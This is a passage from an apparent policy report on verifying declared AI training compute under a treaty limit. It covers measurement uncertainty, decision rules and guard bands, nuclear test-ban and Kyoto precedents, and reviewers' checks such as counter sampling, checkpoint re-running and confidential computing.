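The simplest way to handle a disputed item would be to treat the dispute as another source of uncertainty and widen the interval. JCGM's guide gives some support for this. If someone asks for the thickness of a metal sheet without saying where to measure it, every spot gives a legitimate answer, and JCGM includes the spread between spots in the uncertainty.

That works for the sheet because whoever asked would accept any of the answers. A treaty body would not accept just any total, because some are legal and some are not. If pre-training in the declaration is known to 3%, and the treaty body is equally likely to count generated data or leave it out, mixing the two cases gives a total of 9.56 ± 0.45 and an 18% chance of a violation. But the chance is 35% under one rule and under 1% under the other, so 18% is not correct under either. The 18% also depends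 partly on a guess about what the treaty body will decide, and a treaty body that relied on it would be treating that guess as a measurement.

JCGM's remedy for this kind of uncertainty is to define the quantity more fully, but only as fully as the required accuracy demands. For example, the definition of a steel bar's length must state a temperature if the bar is to be measured to the nearest micrometre, but not if the nearest millimetre is enough. Likewise, only developers near the limit need a rule on how to treat generated data.

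An uncertainty belongs in the interval if a complete set of logs would resolve it, even if it looks like a boundary question. For example, if the rule includes discarded text but the developer no longer knows how much it discarded, the uncertainty is part of the measurement. If the developer knows the exact amount but the rule doesn't specify whether to count it, only the treaty body can settle the question, and the declaration should show totals with and without it.

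A declaration with five open yes-or-no questions has 32 possible totals, too many to list usefully. The developer can give totals for the rules that the treaty body is considering and list every disputed item on its own line, so that reviewers can work out the rest. To remove a line from the uncertainty budget, a reviewer subtracts its variance from the total variance and takes the square root. Without the generated data, the uncertainty in the worked declaration is √(0.81² − 0.24²) = 0.77. Subtracting the standard uncertainty of 0.24 directly would give 0.57, which is far too small. If the removed line shares an error with other lines, the reviewer has to recalculate the whole budget.

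### How far to trust the result

Although the formulas are exact, the numbers that go into them are uncertain. The 0.03 uncertainty in utilization, for example, is someone's judgement. JCGM accepts such judgements and argues that they can be as reliable as statistics, especially when the statistics come from few readings. A standard deviation calculated from ten readings is itself uncertain by 24%, and one calculated from three readings by 52%. An engineer who measures utilization three times and treats the resulting spread of 0.03 as objective may easily be wrong by half.

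Overconfidence is the more serious part of the objection. People tend to make intervals too narrow when they estimate their own errors, and scientists do too. In 1941 the physicist Raymond Birge gave the speed of light as 299,776 kilometres per second with an uncertainty of 4, but the value is now known to be 299,792. The literature on training compute may contain another example. Erben and colleagues repeat an earlier finding that the two counting methods differ by at most a factor of 2. If they always divided the larger count by the smaller, at least one of their 23 pairs must differ by more than that, because their ratios have an average of 1.4 and a standard deviation of 0.68, and numbers between 1 and 2 with that average can't have a standard deviation much above 0.5.

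An interval that is too narrow misleads most when the calculated chance of being over the limit is tiny. If the true uncertainty of the utilization in the worked declaration is 0.045 instead of 0.03, that chance rises only from 43% to 45%, because the estimate is already close to the limit. With good logs and no generated data, the calculated chance was under 1%, but it rises to 9% if pre-training is uncertain by 6% instead of 3%. A reviewer should therefore be more suspicious of a tiny probability than of one near 50%. JCGM gives a similar warning about intervals with a stated probability close to 100%.

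Reviewers can catch some overconfidence by asking the same question in different ways. JCGM gives conversions from several kinds of answer to a standard uncertainty. If an engineer thinks there is an even chance that the utilization was between 0.34 and 0.38, the standard uncertainty is 1.48 times the half-width, or 0.03. The range with a two-in-three chance of containing the utilization should then be about 0.33 to 0.39, and the outer limits about 0.31 to 0.41. An engineer who gives 0.34 to 0.38 for the even chance and 0.33 to 0.39 for the outer limits hasn't thought about the extremes.

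A better test is the developer's record of past estimates, which is easy to build from small runs with complete logs. The staff estimate each run's total from the kind of partial records they would have for a large run, then compare the estimate with the logs. Of 20 well-calibrated 95% intervals, about one should miss the true value, and four or more would miss by chance less than 2% of the time. The developer can also divide each error by its stated standard uncertainty. If the typical result is 2 instead of 1, the stated uncertainties are half as large as they should be, and a reviewer can double the next one. No developer appears to have published such a record.

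A good record on small runs doesn't ensure that the budget includes every use of compute. If nobody asked a team that used 0.5 × 10^24 FLOP on practice tasks for reinforcement learning, the interval in the worked declaration won't account for that compute, even though it puts the total over the limit. JCGM acknowledges that an uncertainty can't cover an effect that nobody has recognised.

JCGM's case for realistic uncertainties also rests on the assumption that whoever reports a measurement can't normally tell in which direction it would be safe to err. A developer close to the limit can tell, because the treaty body's rule for doubtful cases will favour either a narrow interval or a wide one. The treaty body therefore can't rely on the developer's judgement alone for the width of the interval, and should require a written reason for each entry in the budget.

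## Deciding when the interval crosses the threshold

A treaty body that receives an interval of 8.3 to 11.5 × 10^24 FLOP, against a limit of 10^25, needs a decision rule, which fixes in advance how uncertainty will affect the verdict. JCGM's companion guide on such decisions is *The role of measurement uncertainty in conformity assessment* (2012), which OIML, the International Organization of Legal Metrology, also publishes. Its examples include grocery scales, waste water and speeding cars, but the reasoning applies to any quantity with a legal limit.

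With the European Commission's 30% margin, this rule would determine the outcome for every declaration between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.43 × 10^25 FLOP.

### Two kinds of mistake

A treaty body can accept a run that broke the ban, or it can accuse a developer that complied. Metrologists call the chances of these mistakes the consumer's risk and the producer's risk, because a buyer suffers when faulty goods pass inspection and a manufacturer suffers when good ones fail. Better measurement reduces both risks. Without it, the treaty body can reduce one only by increasing the other, which it does by setting its cutoff for accepting declarations below or above the legal limit. The gap between the cutoff and the limit is called a guard band.

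In units of 10^24 FLOP, the limit is 10. Suppose that one run truly used 9.5 and another 11, and that the developers measure both with the 8.2% standard uncertainty of the worked declaration. The chances of each mistake are:

| Rule | Legal run of 9.5 | Illegal run of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge by the best estimate | 26% chance of an accusation | 13% chance of acceptance |
| Accept only if the whole interval is below the limit | 88% chance of refusal | 0.4% chance of acceptance |
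| Find a breach only if the whole interval is above the limit | 0.1% chance of an accusation | 86% chance of acceptance |
| Review every interval that includes the limit | 0.1% chance of an accusation, 88% of a review | 0.4% chance of acceptance, 85% of a review |

The OIML guide treats the choice among such rules as a policy decision that depends on the consequences of accepting a run over the limit and of refusing a legal one. A treaty body that judges by the best estimate treats these two mistakes as equally bad. If it instead requires the whole 95% interval to be below the limit, it refuses any run with more than a 2.3% chance of being over, and so treats an accepted breach as about 42 times as bad as a refused legal run.

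### Judging by the best estimate

Under the simplest rule, the treaty body accepts any declaration whose best estimate is at or below the limit. Metrologists call this simple acceptance, or shared risk because both sides bear the consequences of errors. Every developer has the same limit, and nobody gains by exaggerating or understating uncertainty. But when the best estimate is almost exactly at the limit, the verdict is wrong about half the time.

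The rule gives developers no reason to measure well. A company with rough records can plan a run at 9.99, just as a company with perfect logs can. The rule also gives developers a reason to measure again whenever the first result is too high. Suppose the true total is 10.3 and each independent measurement has a standard uncertainty of 0.5. One measurement has a 27% chance of coming out at 10 or less, but the chance that at least one of three does is 62%. To prevent this, the treaty body would have to fix the method before the run and require developers to submit every result.

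Inspectors of measuring instruments combine simple acceptance with a cap on uncertainty. In an example in the OIML guide, they accept an instrument if its measured error is within the permitted maximum and the doubled standard uncertainty of their test is at most a third of that maximum. A treaty body could similarly refuse to judge any declaration whose doubled uncertainty is above 10%. It would return the worked declaration, at 16%, and ask for better records. If a developer declares exactly the limit of 10 with a doubled uncertainty of 10%, there is about a 2% chance that its true compute is more than 10% over the limit.

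### Accepting only what is clearly below the limit

A treaty body that wants to be sure can require the whole interval to be below the limit, which metrologists call guarded acceptance. ISO 14253-1, an international standard for showing that products meet their specifications, uses this rule by default, with a guard band of two standard uncertainties. If the errors follow a bell curve, an accepted item has at most a 2.3% chance of breaking the specification.

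More precise measurement raises the highest declaration that the treaty body would accept, which is 10 ÷ (1 + 2r), where r is the relative standard uncertainty. The lowest declaration that the body could call a clear breach is 10 ÷ (1 − 2r).

| Standard uncertainty | Highest clearly legal declaration | Lowest clear breach |
|---|---|---|
| 15% (the Commission's margin, read as a 95% interval) | 7.7 | 14.3 |
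| 8.2% (the worked declaration) | 8.6 | 12.0 |
| 3% | 9.4 | 10.6 |
| 1% | 9.8 | 10.2 |

A developer that reduces its uncertainty from 8.2% to 3% can therefore train with about 10% more compute. It would get the same extra allowance by merely claiming 3%, so guarded acceptance is only as strict as the review of the uncertainty budget. If the true uncertainty were 6%, a run declared at 9.4 would have a 16% chance of being over the limit instead of 2.3%.

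The treaty body would also refuse many legal runs, including the run of 9.5 in 88% of cases. Developers who know their ceiling in advance can mostly avoid this by stopping training when their own count reaches it. If inspectors make a separate measurement, however, developers have to stop earlier. When both sides measure with independent errors of 3%, a developer has to stop at about 8.7 by its own count to be 98% sure that the inspectors' figure will be 9.4 or less.

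### Finding a breach only when it is clear

Traffic police do the opposite of guarded acceptance. In an example in the OIML guide, the speed limit is 100 km/h and the radar has a standard uncertainty of 2%. The police want to be 99.9% sure before they issue a ticket, so they have to wait until the radar shows

100 ÷ (1 − 3.09 × 0.02) = 107 km/h.

Guarded rejection suits decisions with serious consequences for the accused. A state, for example, would want strong evidence before imposing sanctions on another.

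However, the rule rewards poor measurement, because a developer with a wider interval can use more compute without being found in breach. At the 99.9% standard, if the standard uncertainty was 3%, the treaty body couldn't call a run a breach until the declaration reached 11.0. At 8.2% the declaration would have to reach 13.4, and at 15% it would have to reach 18.6, almost twice the legal limit. Unlike a driver checked by police radar, the developer controls the measurement. A company that wanted to train the most capable model it could without being caught would therefore delete its counter logs to widen its interval.

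### Sending doubtful cases to review

The treaty body can also accept declarations that are clearly below the limit, find a breach in those clearly above it, and review everything in between. Laboratories that test farm animals for the banned steroid nandrolone work in a similar way. Nandrolone occurs naturally in some animals, so the legal threshold is 2.00 micrograms per litre instead of zero. In the OIML guide's example, a laboratory adds a known amount close to the threshold to ten clean samples, and its readings have a standard deviation of 0.20. To be 95% sure that a sample is over the threshold, it adds a guard band of 1.83 × 0.20 = 0.37 to the threshold. The multiplier is 1.83 instead of the usual 1.64 because the standard deviation comes from only ten readings. A sample that reads 2.37 or more is suspect and goes on to a more reliable test.

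The laboratory starts its follow-up only when a violation is already likely. Under a ban on training, the review would have to start below the limit, because an accepted model can be copied and used long before anyone looks at its records again. Heim and Koessler's advice for filters would also work here: regulators can impose precautionary measures based on a compute figure alone, as long as they can lift them later if they prove unnecessary. For example, the developer might have to keep the model's parameters in a secure facility during the review.

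Some cases will still be undecided when a review ends. If the logs no longer exist, for example, more time won't narrow the interval. The treaty body therefore needs a deadline for reviews and a default decision for cases still undecided by then. If the default is acceptance, developers will treat the review as a delay before a larger run, and those with poor records will benefit most. If the default is refusal, most developers will stay below the review zone, as they would under guarded acceptance.

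A reviewer should keep the first measurement and combine it with the new one, weighting each by its precision. Replacing every unwelcome result would give the developer the same advantage as measuring three times and choosing the lowest figure.

### What reviewers know beforehand

Reviewers usually start with some information about a run. Suppose inspectors approved a plan for 9.0 with a standard uncertainty of 0.4, and the final measurement gives 10.2 ± 0.8. The measurement alone implies a 60% chance of a breach. Combining it with the plan gives a best estimate of 9.24 ± 0.36 and lowers the chance of a breach to about 2%.

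JCGM bases prior knowledge about an item mainly on earlier measurements of similar items. Wrong verdicts are rarer when few items are close to the limit, but under a ban many runs would be. An unverified plan is no evidence, since a developer that intended to cheat would submit the same plan as an honest one. Earlier runs that inspectors have checked are a better basis for prior knowledge.

Requiring an authority's approval before training would make a guard band easier to apply, because the authority could specify the compute total at which training must stop, taking into account the developer's measurement record. Koopmanschap and Barten found this requirement in four of the eight proposals they compared.

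### Nuclear tests and the 150-kiloton limit

The United States and the Soviet Union had this problem for more than a decade. Their 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty limited underground nuclear explosions to 150 kilotons. American scientists estimated the size of Soviet explosions from seismic waves, with an uncertainty factor of 2. For an explosion of exactly 150 kilotons, 95% of measurements would be between 75 and 300 kilotons, according to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), which was critical of US policy.

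Part of the error was systematic. The US formula relied mainly on tests in Nevada, where hot rock weakens seismic waves, while the colder rock under the Soviet test sites transmits them well. An 80-kiloton American explosion in Alaska in 1965 looked like 300 kilotons by the Nevada formula. After the US Air Force began to report Soviet tests well over the limit, its scientific panel agreed in 1977 that the formula needed correcting. To avoid underestimating Soviet tests, the panel chose a correction only about half as large as the data suggested. From 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

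With the best available correction, a few Soviet tests still appeared to exceed the limit, but van der Vink and Paine report that all were within the expected scatter. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, also blamed the differences between the test sites for incorrect claims of Soviet cheating. But according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, sceptics considered the treaty "basically unverifiable" because of the same factor-of-2 uncertainty. *Test ban compliance*, an article in *Science*, also described remote seismic methods as too inaccurate for effective verification.

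The panel mistakenly built its caution into the estimate, which made legal tests look like violations. If it had used the most likely correction and the government had added an explicit guard band, everyone could have seen how much of each accusation came from caution. A treaty body would make the same mistake if, to be safe, it assumed 60% utilization and then treated the resulting total as a measurement.

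The Reagan administration proposed an on-site method called CORRTEX, in which engineers lowered a cable into a hole about ten metres from the explosion and measured how fast the shock wave crushed it. Based on four experiments in Nevada, the administration claimed that the method was accurate to within a factor of 1.3 for explosions above 50 kilotons in familiar kinds of rock. Van der Vink and Paine write that a 1988 study for the US Congress concluded that calibrated seismic methods could do about as well. That year, CORRTEX measured an American test at 155 to 163 kilotons while Soviet scientists watched. Judged by the best estimate, the United States would have broken the treaty. US officials said that the test was below the limit, and the measurement was consistent with that because a factor of 1.3 allows anything from about 120 to 210 kilotons.

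The Senate consented to ratification in September 1990, after the two countries negotiated new verification procedures. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes agreement on a verification system as a condition for ratification. Van der Vink and Paine think the delay had more to do with American disputes over whether to limit testing at all.

Because nobody can predict the yield of a new weapon exactly, the two governments had also agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, an encyclopedia article, reproduces this understanding, under which such breaches would be a cause for concern and either side could ask for consultations.

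A similar clause in an AI treaty would excuse fewer honest mistakes, because a developer can watch its token count and stop. It could cover a counting error discovered after training, or a good-faith misreading of the boundary rule. But it would be riskier, because one training run above the limit produces a model that its owner can copy and use indefinitely. The Nixon and Ford administrations thought that a single nuclear test above the limit would bring little military advantage and that they would detect a sustained programme.

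The comparison has other limits. Seismologists could judge the Soviet record as a whole because random errors partly cancel over hundreds of tests. A company may train only one or two models a year near the threshold, and a wrong assumption about utilization could bias both estimates in the same direction. Hardware counters also can't settle whether the compute used to generate text belongs in the total, whereas a cable beside the explosion could settle a dispute about yield.

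### Kyoto's conservativeness factors

Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that capped the greenhouse-gas emissions of industrial countries, expert teams reviewed each country's emission figures. If an estimate was missing or didn't follow the agreed methods, and the country failed to correct it, the reviewers could calculate a replacement, called an adjustment. They then multiplied it by a conservativeness factor that increased with the uncertainty. The technical guidance that the parties adopted in 2005 gives these factors for emissions during the years when the caps applied:

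| Uncertainty of the estimate (95% interval, either way) | Factor |
|---|---|
| up to 10% | 1.02 |
| over 10%, up to 30% | 1.06 |
| over 30%, up to 50% | 1.12 |
| over 50%, up to 100% | 1.21 |
| over 100% | 1.37 |

The treaty measured reductions against a base year, and the reviewers used factors below 1 for that year because a high starting figure would have made the target easier to meet.

In the worked declaration, the compute for generated data is 0.6 with a standard uncertainty of 40%, so its 95% interval extends about 80% either way. If reviewers recalculated that line and also got 0.6, they would enter

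0.6 × 1.21 = 0.73.

The total would rise from 9.86 to 9.99, just under the limit. If the records were so poor that the interval extended more than 100% either way, the factor would be 1.37, the line would be 0.82 and the total would be 10.08.

This approach penalises poor records only on the lines where they occur. A developer with excellent pre-training logs wouldn't lose part of its allowance on the pre-training line because another team forgot to record how much text it discarded. The reviewers also take the factor from a published table, so the developer gains from slightly understating its uncertainty only if that moves the line into a lower band.

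However, the factors are too small for a ban. They roughly correspond to a 75% chance that the true figure is no higher than the adjusted value, whereas guarded acceptance requires almost 98%. The largest factor is only 1.37, but the compute used to produce purchased text can be uncertain by a factor of ten. For such budget lines, a treaty body would need larger factors or could enter the upper end of the interval.

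Under Kyoto, a country above its emissions cap could buy unused allowances from another country, so an adjustment mainly cost money, whereas nobody can buy permission to exceed a ban. National inventories also combine many sources, so a factor applied to one of them usually changes the total very little, while pre-training alone makes up 90% of the worked declaration. Climate experts could draw on years of data about typical uncertainties for each kind of source. The nearest equivalent for compute is Erben and colleagues' set of 23 models.

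### What the treaty drafts leave open

The treaty drafts offer little guidance on margins for measurement error. Scher and colleagues include thresholds in their outline of an agreement but mention no such margin. Koopmanschap and Barten sort the verification and enforcement measures in eight proposals into 34 categories, and none of the categories covers rules for uncertain totals. A proposal could still include a margin without describing it as an enforcement measure.

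A treaty can use different rules for different purposes. Permission to use or copy a model could depend on guarded acceptance, because the developer controls the records and can plan for the guard band. Sanctions could require guarded rejection, because a false accusation between states could destroy the treaty. The treaty body could also make deleting required logs a separate violation, with penalties that don't depend on the compute total, so that developers don't gain by keeping poor records.

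The width of the guard band should reflect only measurement uncertainty. Scher and colleagues already chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce dangerous capabilities. If negotiators widened the guard band for the same reason, they would count that risk twice. JCGM keeps the two uncertainties separate by treating the legal limit as fixed, however uncertain its basis. If a treaty body thinks a run of 9.9 × 10^23 FLOP is too dangerous, it should lower the threshold openly, so that the same limit applies to developers with good and poor records.

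## How reviewers could check each component

Every decision rule uses the declared interval, and the developer supplies both its centre and its width. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, writes that the EU, the UK and the United States have all relied on compute figures that developers report themselves, and that none of them has an independent technical way to verify those figures. A treaty body would need a review team that can ask for evidence on each line of the budget, repeat the calculation and state how large an error it would have noticed.

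### Evidence for each line

Erben and colleagues say a developer should keep documents ready on the number of chips assigned to each stage, the measured utilization, the running time, the method and assumptions behind the total, and the model's architecture. Ideally the developer would also provide a formula for each stage and link it to the supporting documents. Under a ban, the file should also contain the evidence for each standard uncertainty.

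| Line | Evidence to ask for | What reviewers recalculate | Smallest error they could expect to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | chip inventory, scheduler and training logs, invoices | chips × hours for each job | about 3% |
| Peak throughput | datasheet, number format, clock log | arithmetic units × operations per cycle × average clock speed | about 3%; without a clock log, about 14% |
| Utilization | counter logs, a test run of the training program | operations performed ÷ peak | about 12% |
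| Tokens and operations per token | model configuration, checkpoints, loss curve | steps × batch size × text length, then operations per token | 3–6% |
| Repeated and rewound steps | checkpoint log with the step number at each restart | length of each lost stretch | under 1% of the run |
| Generated text | log of every token written, including discarded ones | 2 × active parameters × tokens | 6–8%; without a log, a factor of several |
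| Purchased text | invoice, seller's statement | price, or tokens × model size | a factor of several |

The last column is a judgement based on the uncertainties that a developer with good records can defend. It assumes that reviewers measure about as well as the developer and investigate only differences so large that honest error would produce them in no more than about 1 in 20 comparisons.

Reviewers should start with the component that has the largest effect on the total. In the worked example, which declares 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP against a limit of 10^25, a 12% error in utilization changes the total by about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, while the same relative error in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning changes it by 0.05 × 10^24 FLOP.

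### Chips, hours and cloud records

Counting chips needs no new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes inspectors who visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. The inspectors can also note each chip's type and look up its peak throughput on the datasheet. A government might not trust the datasheet if the chip maker and the developer are from the same country. In that case, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests comparing the chip with a known one, or taking it apart and scanning its circuits.

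If the developer rents its chips, reviewers can use the cloud company's records, which the developer didn't write. Cloud companies already log the number and type of chips, the hours and the network traffic for billing. Erben and colleagues would multiply the chips' peak throughput by the hours and an assumed utilization. This gives only an upper limit on the developer's training compute, because the developer may have used some of the time for other work.

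Ansari rates billing records as usable now, but one company's records cover only its own chips, and a developer that owns its data centre has no outside supplier to ask. The records are also weaker evidence when the cloud company and the developer belong to the same group. Access is also a problem for the EU, because about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest a voluntary scheme in which developers ask their cloud companies for the data as proof of compliance. A treaty that requires approval before training could make this a condition.

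Software can also help sort the hours by type of work. Ansari cites classifiers that used signals such as power use and network traffic to recognise AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Those results came from cooperative settings, and he notes that nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against users who try to mislead them.

### Utilization

For very large clusters, Erben and colleagues would accept averages in place of a log from every chip. Reviewers can check an average by choosing chips and hours at random and asking for only those counter logs. Suppose utilization averages 36%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across chip-hours. A sample of 400 chip-hours, out of 6.9 million in the worked declaration, estimates the average with a standard error of half a point, or 1.4% of its value. The developer has to keep all the logs, because it can't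 know which ones the reviewers will choose, but it hands over very few.

A random sample doesn't reveal an error that all the counters share. To look for one, reviewers can run the declared training program on a smaller set of the same chips and calculate the number of operations independently. Chips in a small cluster usually wait less for data, so the utilization in the test is better treated as an upper limit for the full run than as an estimate of it.

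The H100 already has counters for operations, memory traffic and power. Its maker designed them for debugging, and anyone with access to the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) can reach them. Ansari considers them the weakest on-chip metering option against a determined adversary, but a reasonable one where developers cooperate.

Electricity meters are independent of the chips' own software. For scale, training the language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. Baker and colleagues would multiply the power by the number of operations per unit of energy and add up the result over the run. The number of operations per unit of energy is hard to determine because it depends on the number format, memory traffic, clock speed and weather. Meta noticed that Llama 3's training speed varied by 1–2% with the time of day.

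Baker and colleagues expect a meter reading to narrow the workload only to a set of possibilities. Meters on individual chips would be more precise than one for the whole building, but they would require changes to the servers. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring misclassifies other work as AI training. For now, reviewers should use meters mainly to check chip-hours.

Reviewers who can't measure utilization could assume that the developer worked efficiently and calculate how many chip-hours the declared operations should have taken. Baker and colleagues warn that this can make honest developers look guilty. In the worked declaration, true utilization is 36%. If reviewers assume that an efficient developer would reach 45%, the declared pre-training explains only 5.5 million of the 6.9 million chip-hours, and a fifth of the cluster's time looks undeclared. Baker and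 colleagues suggest assuming a utilization that developers can reach in practice and offering technical help to those who fall short.

### Checkpoints, loss curves and re-running

Reviewers can check the token count against files that the training program saves anyway. The number of steps times the batch size times the sequence length should equal the declared token count, and the step numbers in the checkpoints should match the log. Reviewers can also measure the loss of several checkpoints on text they choose and compare it with the developer's loss curve. These checks catch mistakes such as a wrong batch size, but they don't prove that the declared steps produced the checkpoints.

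Repeating part of the training run gives stronger evidence. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) brought this idea into the debate on AI rules, building on a 2021 technique called proof of learning. In Shavit's scheme, the chips' firmware occasionally saves a snapshot of the model's parameters. The developer keeps enough records to show inspectors which training run produced the snapshot, and governments track the supply of chips so that nobody can collect a large number unnoticed.

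In the test Baker and colleagues describe, a reviewer picks two neighbouring checkpoints at random, resumes training from the earlier one on the declared data and compares the result with the later one. A close match supports the declaration but doesn't prove it. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might be able to fake results it never computed, so reviewers would need other tests as well.

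Sampling reduces the compute this test needs. If the run in the worked declaration saved a checkpoint every 30 minutes for 36 days, it has 1,728 stretches between checkpoints. If 5% of them did not happen as declared, re-running about 60 random stretches gives a 95% chance of including at least one of these. This takes 240,000 chip-hours, or 3.5% of the pre-training, and would keep 500 similar chips busy for about three weeks. If only 1% did not happen as declared, reviewers would have to re-run about 280 stretches, a sixth of the run, for the same chance.

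Reviewers also have to decide how close a match is close enough. *SciCheck* (2026) notes that two honest runs with different random starting values end with different but equally valid parameters, so a reviewer can't retrain the model from scratch and expect the same result. It proposes that the developer publish its data, architecture and settings before training. Checkers then look through the training snapshots for statistical anomalies and re-run a few segments, accepting results that match within a tolerance. As with a guard band, setting the tolerance too tight rejects honest runs, and setting it too loose accepts false ones.

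According to Baker and colleagues, a 2023 study by Choi and others found that random differences between chips were small compared with the signs of a false declaration. The study also supported further safeguards, such as setting the data order at random so that the developer can't choose it, and checking that each checkpoint has partly memorised the data it was last trained on. But Baker and colleagues describe the tests so far as limited.

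Random ordering doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because the model generates its own data during training. The method is therefore weakest on the kind of training that has grown fastest. Re-running also confirms only the declared path, so reviewers still need the scheduler log to find abandoned branches and stretches of training that were rewound.

Three of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include re-running, among them those by Baker and colleagues and by Scher and Thiergart. Harack and colleagues (2025) leave it out but include cryptographic proofs of training, on-site inspectors, and verification devices on and off the chips.

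### Counting operations as they happen

Some researchers would replace much of this checking with hardware that counts operations itself. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a separate processor that tracks the operations behind every intermediate result and passes on the count as a receipt. Adding up the receipts from the random starting values to the finished model would give the model's total compute. The processors would need detailed records to avoid counting the same work twice, but *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) estimates that a log with a million separate sources would take up only about 30 megabytes.

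Baker and colleagues also discuss devices that record a random sample of the data passing between servers. Reviewers would compare this sample with the declared work. They could see all the traffic between chips only if manufacturers redesigned the equipment that carries it.

These methods could eventually nearly eliminate the uncertainty in utilization. But Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. A treaty signed soon would have to rely on records, inspections, meters and, if states agree to it, re-running.

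### Generated, shared and purchased data

Generated text is easy to check if the developer logged it. A reviewer recalculates that line of the budget from the logged tokens, then has the same model regenerate a sample of the text. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) estimates that such sampling for all the traffic on OpenRouter, which passes users' requests to many companies' models, would take 0.001% to 0.16% of the computation, or about 3 to 275 ordinary server processors running all day.

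Reviewers could check a synthetic training set by regenerating a sample of it, which would take very little compute. If a model with 100 billion active parameters wrote a trillion tokens, regenerating one text in 10,000 would take 2 × 10^19 FLOP, or a little over a day on one H100 at 20% utilization. But if the developer logged only the text it kept for training, reviewers can't regenerate the rest, and the sample may match perfectly even though the declared compute for generating the text is several times too low.

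Clusters that serve customers and generate training text at the same time are harder to check. Suppose the counters on such a cluster show a total of 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP, and customers' bills account for 1.4 × 10^24. The remaining 0.6 × 10^24 is the estimate for generated data. If the total and the billed amount are each uncertain by 5%, the uncertainty of the difference is 0.12 × 10^24, or 20%. This larger relative uncertainty is another reason to log each job separately.

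Purchased text is the hardest component to check because another company holds the evidence. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes that an auditor inspect random samples of outside data, verify the sources and confirm that people wrote it. The compute log would include a digital fingerprint of the data, which reviewers could match with the auditor's statement. Baker and colleagues suggest a similar test, in which the developer shows where a random sample of its data came from, but warn that verifying those origins may be difficult. If a model wrote the text, the seller could give the treaty body the model's size and token count in confidence, without telling the buyer.

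### An uncertainty with nothing behind it

When a line in the budget has a stated uncertainty but no record to support it, reviewers should first calculate how much it affects the uncertainty of the total. In the worked declaration, doubling the uncertainty of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from 0.10 to 0.20 × 10^24 FLOP raises the uncertainty of the total only from 0.81 to 0.83 × 10^24 FLOP, so it isn't worth disputing.

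If the line does matter, reviewers should ignore the stated value and use the widest range that the surviving records allow. The worked declaration gives generated data as 0.6 ± 0.24. If the only surviving record is the shared cluster's total of 2.0, with no customer bills to subtract, the true figure could be anything from 0 to 2.0. Treating every value in that range as equally likely changes the line to 1.0 ± 0.58 and the total to 10.3 ± 0.96. The chance that the run broke the ban then rises from 43% to about 61%.

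This is harsh on an engineer whose guess of 0.6 was right, but it gives the developer a reason to keep logs. Reviewers should publish the range and the reasoning, and leave any extra penalty for a poor estimate to the treaty's rules.

### Models that perform better than they should

Erben and colleagues also suggest that a regulator could estimate a model's training compute from its test scores, because scaling laws predict a model's loss from its compute, and the loss predicts its test scores. The regulator would need no secret information and could use this method to spot-check models that developers declare to be far below the threshold.

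Checking declared compute against a model's performance can reveal only very large errors. Techniques applied after the main training run can improve a model so much that an honest declaration could look wrong by a factor of ten. A surprisingly high score is a reason to ask for the logs, but it would be unfair to treat it as evidence of a breach.

### Trade secrets

The most useful evidence is often the most secret. Erben and colleagues note that developers may regard the architecture and the size of the training data as proprietary, while utilization figures are usually less sensitive. A review based on chip records therefore exposes less confidential information, but it can't show which operations belong to which line of the budget. Re-running is the most intrusive check, because it requires giving the code, the data and the model's parameters to a reviewer who, under a treaty, may work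 for a rival state.

One partial remedy is a small data centre that both sides trust, which Baker and colleagues call a trusted cluster. The reviewers supply and guard the chips, while the developer controls everything that leaves the building and can limit the output to a few numbers, or to "pass" or "fail". Scher and Thiergart call such a facility "a tall order".

Another remedy is Confidential Computing, a feature of some chips that keeps data encrypted except inside a program that both sides have approved. The chip signs the result to show which program produced it. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) applies this to fine-tuning and text generation. The company records its work in blocks, and the customer recomputes selected blocks inside the protected hardware, accepting small rounding differences. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried Confidential Computing in a pilot of confidential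 model evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined.

Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough to withstand a hostile state. They cite an Intel report of 55 weaknesses found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's products for confidential computing and related security. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for immature technology, but a state would then have to let foreign inspectors into its data centres, which is a political problem rather than an engineering one.

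Uncertainty budgets reveal fairly little. For most declarations, reviewers could start with the chip-based lines and averages, and ask for the architecture, data and code only if the interval reaches the treaty threshold.

### Runs that nobody declares

Sceptics can object that this effort goes into the wrong problem, because an uncertainty budget describes honest error. A developer that hides a training run can still submit a perfect budget for the runs it declares, and checking that budget more precisely will not reveal the hidden run. Koopmanschap and Barten treat checking declared compute and finding hidden facilities as separate tasks. They expect the search for hidden facilities to be the first part of enforcement to fail as thresholds drop, since smaller sites are harder to tell from ordinary buildings.

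Satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, but they could miss smaller ones. A site just under that size could hold nearly 10,000 H100s, which at 40% utilization would perform about 10^24 FLOP in three days. Governments would therefore have to track chips from the factory as well as look for buildings. They would start with incomplete information, since Epoch AI could trace only 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them.

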